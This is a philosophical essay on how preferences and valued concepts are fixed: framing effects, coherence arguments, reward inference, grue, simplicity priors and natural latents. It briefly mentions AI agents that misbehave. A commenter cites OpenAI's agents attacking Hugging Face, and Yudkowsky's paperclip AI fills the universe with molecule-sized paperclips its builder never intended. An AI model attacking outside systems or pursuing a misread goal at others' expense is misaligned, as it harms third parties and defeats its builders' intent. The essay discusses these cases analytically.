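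Sen argued that we can't call a set of choices inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. Two choices don't contradict each other the way two statements can. Choosing a big apple on one occasion and a small one on another is inconsistent only if we suppose that you wanted the tastiest fruit and nothing else. If you also wanted to leave your friend the better apple, there is no conflict. Similarly, the man's shopping violates Afriat's condition only if he wants the same things on both days.

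Mamou defends decision theory by arguing that it was meant to judge preferences under a description assumed to be complete, not bare choices. Savage required a description of the states to "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". A textbook example about betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn assumes that you care about the money and not the beauty of the colours. Maurice is irrational under the description "home, Rome, mountaineering", but rational if we add cowardice. He can't claim that both descriptions contain everything he cares about, but decision theory doesn't determine which of them does.

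On this defence, the onlooker tests a claim about utility together with a description of the outcomes. If he says that the man at the shop always wants as much tea and coffee as possible and cares about nothing else, two purchases are enough to refute him. He can then give up either the claim about utility or the description. By Popper's standard, he should have settled the description before he saw the purchases.

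Mamou uses a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to show how much depends on the way outcomes are described. A disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But when the experimenters describe the first programme as one in which 400 people die, most people prefer the gamble. These preferences are inconsistent if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome. A defender of the subjects could insist that being saved differs from not dying, and decision theory alone couldn't prove otherwise.

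Jeffrey's theory doesn't avoid the problem either, although its results don't depend on how finely we divide a proposition. The desirability of "Maurice stays at home" is an average over staying with and without cowardice. If staying is worth 2 when it is cowardly and 10 when it isn't, and he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it would be cowardly, staying at home is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8. But as Mamou points out, Maurice can reply that he was never offered this average. He chose the outcome worth 10 when he turned down Rome, and he rejected the one worth 2 when he went mountaineering.

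Mamou wants a separate theory to determine which descriptions are admissible. His defence therefore keeps decision theory from being empty, but it doesn't help an observer who has to choose between two descriptions.

### Coherence and goals

People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued about the same problem. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one she prefers. A trader can take her from an apple to a cherry to a banana and back to the apple, leaving her three cents poorer. Coherence arguments like this one suggest that a very capable agent would avoid such losses and so behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Some inferred that it would also pursue goals, and would be dangerous if those goals were even slightly wrong.

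Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. It doesn't seem to have a goal, and it has no reason to acquire resources. So we can't infer that a machine has goals just because we can describe it as maximising expected utility. Paying three cents doesn't prove that the trader's customer made a mistake either, because she might enjoy the swaps. Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, compares this to an airline boasting that it has "money pumped" you. Travellers who fly out and back have paid to end up where they started, but they wanted the trip.

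In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah's conclusion, arguing that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour they don't forbid. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks Shah overlooks why anyone would describe a system as maximising utility. If that is a good way to model the system, its behaviour will look goal-directed.

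In the discussion of his post, Shah treats a utility function as a compact description of choices, which helps to explain when one is useful. With 100 outcomes, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to choose between. An onlooker who knows how an agent ranks the outcomes can predict all 4,950 choices from a list of 100 items, and any of those predictions could be wrong. This works because the same outcome appears in many choices. But a history that includes the agent's own acts happens only once, so an onlooker who uses U still has to list what the agent does in every situation.

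Restricting what utilities can depend on would also make the theory easier to refute. If the woman with the fruit cares only about what she ends up holding, her three swaps were a mistake. But Shah points out that utilities that depend only on how things are at a given moment leave out some of what we care about. For example, a person who wants to keep her promises also cares about what she said last week.

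A commenter on Shah's post, writing after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, thought Shah had missed the point of the original argument. The commenter argued that training that grades an AI on later outcomes penalises strategies that go round in circles, so it would weed out an AI that infinitely preferred circular histories. A system with such arbitrary preferences, the commenter added, would have been too incoherent to carry out the attack. Another participant replied that this argument supplies the premise Shah had said was missing, that outcomes are what matter to the agent. Shah accepts that there can be good reasons to expect such an agent, but claims that they come from facts about how people build and train AI, which a coherence theorem doesn't contain.

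### Wanting the opposite

So far we have assumed that people are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into a policy. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. An onlooker who knows her entire policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

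Suppose a woman takes her umbrella whenever the barometer falls. At least four pairs fit.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To stay dry | Well |
| To get wet | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | She follows this policy whatever she wants |
| To take the umbrella exactly when this policy says so | She does whatever gives the most reward at once |

The last pair is related to the trivial utility function. The third shows that any reward function fits any policy, since we can always assume a planner that ignores the reward. More observations don't help, because the onlooker already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

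We would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and prove that, in a reasonable programming language, choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, since applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has a million binary digits, and applying a planner takes another 100. Then no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 digits. But the program for the policy can be turned into either of the last two pairs in the table by adding a few digits, say 100, so each of these pairs needs at most 1,000,100 digits, which is within 200 of the minimum.

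A realistic account of the woman would probably be longer, because it would have to say how strong each of her biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't claim to prove it. They do prove that reversing both the reward and the planner hardly changes the length of the program. The hypothesis that she wants to get wet and plans as badly as possible is therefore about as simple as the one that she wants to stay dry and plans well. A short description of her behaviour may show a pattern in it, but we can't tell from it whether she likes the result.

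Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever someone does to help her, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

As in Dai's simplicity weighting, the lengths depend on the programming language. We could design a language in which the realistic account is one digit long, but we would first have to know which account was realistic.

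Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the onlooker needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They infer that people already share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational. The assumptions limit what the onlooker may say about a person's planning, much as Broome's rule limits how he may divide up the outcomes. If he also has to find out how much the person cares about each world, he needs further assumptions, because Ann, Beth and Carol all plan perfectly and take the umbrella on the same days.

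## Can the concepts an agent values be fixed independently of its interests?

An agent can't say how much she cares about each of infinitely many worlds one at a time, so she has to describe her concern by kinds of world, as in "I care most about simple worlds". Such a statement limits what she can do only if she didn't define the kind to get the result she wanted.

Suppose a man wants to spend all his savings tonight. He tells his bank manager that he cares only about midnight worlds, which obey our physical laws until midnight tonight and no laws afterwards. Spending the money is worth 10 to him in any world. Keeping it is worth 50 in a lawful world, where the laws continue to hold, and nothing in a midnight world. If a share m of his concern goes to midnight worlds and the rest to lawful ones, keeping the money is worth 50 × (1 − m), so spending it is better when m is more than 0.8.

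Everything the man has seen so far fits a midnight world and a lawful one equally well. If the sun rises tomorrow as usual, he can say that he meant the following midnight. If he may change the set every morning, he has ruled nothing out. Even if we forbade that, he would still have picked tonight's set because it lets him spend the money. To object to the set itself, the bank manager needs a standard for kinds of worlds that doesn't depend on what the man wants.

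### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that such a standard is hard to find even for ordinary predictions. He invented the word "grue". In the version in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or blue and nobody has. Observing a thousand green emeralds seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. But those emeralds are also grue, and if all emeralds are grue, the next new one will be blue.

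Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. We might find "grue" suspicious because we define it using a time. But suppose someone grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if observed before now and green otherwise. They would define "green" as grue if observed before now and bleen otherwise, and would find "green" suspicious for the same reason.

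The man can do the same with worlds. Let's call a moment "flawful" if it is before midnight and lawful, or after midnight and lawless. A midnight world is flawful throughout, while a lawful world is flawful only until midnight. If "flawful" is his basic word, he thinks that the worlds he cares about are uniform and that the ones his bank manager cares about change at midnight.

Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in far more successful predictions. "Lawful" is better entrenched than "flawful" for the same reason. But the record of successful predictions reflects which words people have found useful, so it isn't independent of their interests. All of those predictions also came true before midnight tonight, and until then "lawful" and "flawful" apply to the same moments.

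### Simpler in which language?

Simplicity looks like a better standard. Consider again a computer that reads an endless string of binary digits and runs whatever program the string begins with. A program for midnight worlds runs our laws until midnight, then uses the rest of the string to determine what happens next. Those digits follow no pattern, so the world becomes lawless. The program must specify which midnight. About five trillion days have passed since the Big Bang, so this takes about 42 digits unless the date is easy to describe. Midnight worlds therefore get less than a four-trillionth of the weight of lawful ones, so the man should keep his savings.

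However, the length of a program depends on the language. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that this dependence has a limit. If L_A(w) and L_B(w) are the lengths of the shortest programs for a world w in two general-purpose languages A and B, then

|L_A(w) − L_B(w)| ≤ k for every world w

The constant k depends on the two languages but not on the world. To prove this invariance theorem, we write an interpreter in A, a program that lets A's computer run programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, so a world's shortest program in A is longer than its shortest program in B by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped.

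The theorem doesn't guarantee that k is small, but the man needs only a small k. Suppose he designs a language whose computer runs the midnight program unless the string begins with 111. If it does, the computer discards those three digits and reads the rest in the ordinary language. Every ordinary program is then at most three digits longer in his language than in the ordinary one. But the seven eighths of strings that don't begin with 111 all run the midnight program. If we count only lawful worlds and midnight worlds, the weights are as follows.

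| | Ordinary language | The man's language |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for lawful worlds | Nearly 1 | 1/8 |
| Concern for midnight worlds | Less than 1 in 4 trillion | 7/8 |
| Value of spending the money | 10 | 10 |
| Value of keeping it | Nearly 50 | 6.25 |

If the sun rises tomorrow, the man will have no midnight worlds left to care about, and he will become as prudent as anyone else. To stay reckless for longer, he can divide the strings that begin with 111 in the same way, so that seven eighths of them run worlds that lose their laws tomorrow night, and repeat this for each later night. Each extra night takes three more digits, so with 99 digits he can go to bed 33 nights in a row with seven eighths of his concern on worlds that lose their laws that night.

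If a change of language makes one world's program 100 binary digits longer relative to another's, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. A hundred binary digits can store about thirteen typed letters, and an interpreter for a real programming language is usually much longer.

The post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* proposes weighting possible experiences by how short a program can specify them. The shortest length depends on which machine runs the program, though only up to a constant. One reader objected that this constant is enough to make the proposal fit almost any laws of physics we might have observed. Another asked which machine to use, and the author had no idea and wasn't sure why there would be a good argument for choosing one.

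If we allowed only simple languages, we would still have to choose a language in which to measure their simplicity. As with green and grue, each language is simpler when described in itself. In the ordinary language, the man's language takes a long description, because the description has to include the midnight program. In his own language, it takes no description, and the ordinary one takes three digits.

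### What a finite brain can care about

Dai's point that our brains hold a finite amount of information seems to offer a limit that nobody chose. It rests on an inequality. Suppose a program of n digits can calculate a person's caring measure c, and let U be a simplicity weighting. Then, for every world w,

U(w) ≥ 2^(−n) × c(w)

This holds because a share 2^(−n) of all strings begins with the program that calculates c. The computer can use the rest of each such string to select a world in the proportions that c specifies, so these strings alone give w a weight of 2^(−n) × c(w). (The exact statement adds a small constant to n for the selection instructions.) The amount anyone cares about a world, c(w), is therefore at most 2^n times its simplicity weight, U(w).

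If a billion digits are enough to describe how someone spreads her concern, 2^n is a 1 followed by about 300 million zeros. The man with the savings needed a much smaller factor, since he only had to make midnight worlds a few trillion times as important as they are in the ordinary language. The inequality does rule out some concerns. Nobody can care only about one particular lawless world whose history takes a trillion trillion random digits to write down, because no brain could store the description. But it doesn't rule out caring about worlds that are lawful until midnight and lawless after, because that description is only a few words long.

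The requirement that weights add up to one sets another limit, which is just as weak. At most 1,000 worlds can have a weight of a thousandth or more, and a similar cap holds for any other positive weight, so an agent who spreads her concern over infinitely many programs must give very little to each sufficiently long one. But she can choose how long that is. She could prefer longer programs to shorter ones for the first 10^30 programs and favour shorter ones only after that.

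Dai didn't propose the simplicity weighting as a standard for what we ought to care about, and warned that it might distract us from finding out what we do care about.

### Equal concern for every program

Dai suggested that someone could arrive at a simplicity weighting without preferring simplicity, by caring equally about every string of digits. If this works, the weighting follows from fairness, which is a more widely shared value than a preference for short programs.

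Kokotajlo replied that this seemed to be a version of Solomonoff's method and to have the same problem with the choice of language. The problem is serious. If the man cares equally about every string in his language, seven eighths of his concern goes to midnight worlds. He could get nearly any other computable weighting in the same way, by designing a computer that reserves most strings for it and leaves a few for everything else. The derivation is therefore circular as a defence of simplicity, because equal concern for strings favours simple worlds only if we have already chosen a language in which their programs are short.

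It also depends on what counts as a separate program, which two of Garrabrant's readers disagreed about. A program of ten digits becomes two programs of eleven digits if we add a 0 or a 1 that the computer never reads, and four programs of twelve digits if we add two. One reader counted all of these, which gives simple worlds more copies. The other said it was a matter of dispute whether unread digits make a different program. If they don't, each program counts once however short it is, and we again have infinitely many items that can't all have the same positive weight.

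### Natural properties and useful kinds

David Lewis thought that the world itself determines which language is right. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he distinguished a few perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, from the countless others. Things that share a natural property really are alike, whereas a definition can group things as grue even if they are not alike.

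Lewis needed this distinction for his theory of laws, which says that the laws of nature belong to the summary of the world that best combines simplicity with information. He noticed that you could make any summary simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the summary is true. The summary then becomes "everything is F". This is the man's trick with his language, and Lewis blocked it by requiring the basic words of the summary to stand for perfectly natural properties.

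If Lewis is right, there is a fact about which language to use, and "flawful" isn't one of its basic words. The 42 digits in the midnight program then count toward its length. But we need to know which properties are natural. We learned about mass and charge by assuming that the past was a guide to the future, and the man's set calls that assumption into question. Mass and charge also don't help much in comparing our world with the Game of Life, whose cells have neither.

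Even with the right language, the man could ask why he should care about worlds according to how natural they are. Lewis did apply naturalness to desires, but as a rule for interpreting people. He said we should presume that someone wants a long life, rather than a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. Armstrong and Mindermann's onlooker needs this presumption, among others, and with it would say that the man simply wants to enjoy himself tonight. But the presumption doesn't show that the man can't care about midnight worlds, or that he would be wrong to.

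Some philosophers of science think that nature contains many real divisions and that our purposes determine which ones we use to classify things. John Dupré, who calls his view "promiscuous realism", pointed out that botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, while gardeners and cooks don't think of them as lilies. Both groups classify by real similarities. Philip Kitcher made a similar case for species in 1984. Biologists who study interbreeding and biologists who study ancestry may divide the same organisms differently without either group being mistaken.

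On this view, interests select from the similarities that exist, so a kind must reflect a real similarity as well as serve an interest. A cook who groups onions with garlic will find that they behave alike in dishes she hasn't tried yet. John Stuart Mill drew a related contrast between real kinds, whose members share countless features, and classes such as white things, which share only their whiteness. The midnight worlds have much in common until midnight, but they share all of that with the lawful worlds. They differ from the lawful worlds in having lawless futures, which have nothing in common except their lawlessness.

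This gives the bank manager a reason to say that midnight worlds are a poor kind for scientific purposes. But the man isn't doing science, and neither Dupré nor Kitcher lists which interests are permissible. Someone who cares more about his own family than about other families isn't sorting people into kinds that would interest a biologist either.

### Where values draw the line

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Unnatural Categories* that we often draw boundaries by what we value. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. Both destroy an organ, and someone who only wanted to predict their effects would have no special reason to separate them. We call the second fatal because we care far more about brains than about kidneys. Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws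 it. His hardest case is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal dispute over whether to keep her alive. A scan could show how much of her brain was left, but no experiment could settle whether she was still a person in the sense that matters morally.

Yudkowsky adds that the same difficulty arises for an AI built to make paperclips. Its builder shows it examples of paperclips and near misses such as staples. The AI might then fill the universe with molecule-sized paperclips, which the builder would not have counted as paperclips but never thought to rule out. One of his readers explained that this problem is worse for goals than for descriptions, because whoever pursues a goal may bring about cases that nobody has met. The goal therefore has to specify in advance how far borderline cases count, whereas a description only has to sort the things we meet,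 and we can invent a new word if something strange turns up.

This problem is extreme for a caring measure, because the measure has to cover every possible world. We can predict the weather without deciding whether a world with one miracle is lawful, but someone who cares only about lawful worlds has to decide. Benya, who found a world with a single disorderly event "pretty simple", would reach a different answer from the one a strict simplicity weighting implies.

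Under this account, the man can still call midnight worlds the ones that matter. But the boundary between fatal and merely dangerous poisons comes from a concern for brains that people also show in hospitals and when they buy bicycle helmets. The man hasn't pointed to any other concern that would lead him to the midnight set.

Zack M. Davis (2021) argues in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* that our values affect categories only by determining which features we want to predict and how much each kind of error matters. The data then determine the boundary. Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 8 at random and we have to guess it. The best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25, even though both rule out half the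 possibilities. If we want to know how big the number is, the second division is better, whatever we would like the number to be.

Davis applies this to an imaginary factory that sorts blue egg-shaped objects, which contain the metal vanadium, from red cubes, which don't. Before an object is labelled, the average squared error in predicting its features is 13.63. Labels that follow the natural clusters reduce the error to 1.38, while gerrymandered labels reduce it only to 4.12. The gerrymandered labels could still be best for somebody. If the factory pays its supplier two dollars for each object labelled an egg and one dollar for each labelled a cube, an engineer who secretly owns a share of the supplier can profit by writing a program that labels some cubes as eggs. Davis concludes that people who choose such boundaries are usually trying to deceive others or themselves.

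The midnight set resembles the engineer's labels, since its only merit is what it does for the man who drew it. But one reader objected that a person who openly states an odd boundary deceives nobody, and the man has stated his. He can also cite Davis's concession in the discussion that how close two things are depends entirely on which features we choose to compare. If we care only about whether a number is odd or even, 2 is closer to 12,342 than to 3. Midnight worlds likewise form a tight cluster if the man cares only about how flawful a world is.

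Davis would look for the source of such a preference in what the man brings about in many different situations. The bank manager could test him by offering to buy his house for the price of a good dinner, with the dinner served tonight and the house handed over tomorrow. Someone who cared only about midnight worlds would accept, and would also agree to a painful operation tomorrow in return for a glass of wine tonight. If the man refuses, the midnight set was an excuse for spending his savings. If he accepts every such offer, he isn't adjusting the set to suit himself, because he sticks to it even when he loses his house.

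The test doesn't require a theory of which kinds are natural. But it tests sincerity, and someone who passes it still cares about a set of worlds that looks arbitrary to everyone else, as the person devoted to worlds with a teapot does.

### Concepts that different agents must share

In the same discussion, another commenter suggested that we can find the features in the statistics of the world instead of choosing them. For example, a good concept of a tree captures everything trees have in common, so once we have it, studying one tree gives us no further information about another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) develops this idea into a theorem about when two agents with different ways of thinking must share a concept. The agents might be people from different cultures, scientists before and after a revolution, or a person and an AI system.

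A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose two people watch 1,000 rolls of a loaded die. One of them explains the results by the die's bias, while the other may use quite different concepts. The theorem assumes that

- they give the same probabilities to everything they might observe,
- they divide the observations into the same parts, such as the first 500 rolls and the last 500, and
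- each person's latent variable accounts for everything the parts have to do with each other, so that someone who knows its value can learn nothing about one part from the other.

Wentworth and Lorell call this last condition mediation. The bias satisfies it, because someone who already knows the bias can't improve her predictions of the last 500 rolls by looking at the first 500. The bias also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, because we can estimate it fairly accurately from either half alone. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Another example is the temperature of a gas. We can measure it in any small region, and once we know it, examining one region doesn't help us predict anything more about a distant one.

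Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one person's variable is a natural latent, the other person can calculate it from her own, whatever her own is. Each half of the rolls is enough to determine the bias, and her variable accounts for everything the halves share, so it must contain the bias too. If hers is also a natural latent, each can calculate the other's, and they have the same concept under different names. The converse also holds. The second person could use the first 500 rolls as her variable, or the last 500, so the only concepts she is certain to be able to reconstruct are those that each half determines on its own.

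The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. The two majorities are nearly always the same. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. So someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

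Natural latents don't always exist. Exact ones require the parts to be completely independent once we know some quantity that each part determines. A comment on the earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* says it is an open question which kinds of environments and agents produce many of them. But where they exist, they are the best candidates we have seen for concepts that don't depend on anybody's interests. A cook and a physicist who make the same predictions about a pan of water will both have a concept equivalent to its temperature, whatever they want the water for.

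We can test the midnight set by dividing events into two parts, those before midnight and those after it. The concept we are testing is the distinction between lawful worlds and midnight worlds. We can tell which kind of world this is from the events after midnight, but not from those before it, because they are the same in both. The distinction therefore fails the redundancy condition, and nothing guarantees that other agents will share it. But this counts equally against "lawful world" and "midnight world", since they are the two sides of one distinction.

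The bank manager could reply that the failure is tiny, because midnight worlds have almost no weight. If their weight is one in four trillion, someone who has seen only today's events has about 0.00000000001 bits of uncertainty about which kind of world this is. She can ignore the distinction and treat the laws of physics as a natural latent connecting today with tomorrow. But by the weights of the man's language, the uncertainty is 0.54 bits, nearly ten times the figure for Carol's coin. Whether a concept is natural in this sense depends on the weights, and the theorem assumes that both agents already have the same ones. The man and his bank manager agree about everything up to midnight, so they may share every concept they need for describing today, but they give different weights to what happens tomorrow, so the theorem doesn't apply there.
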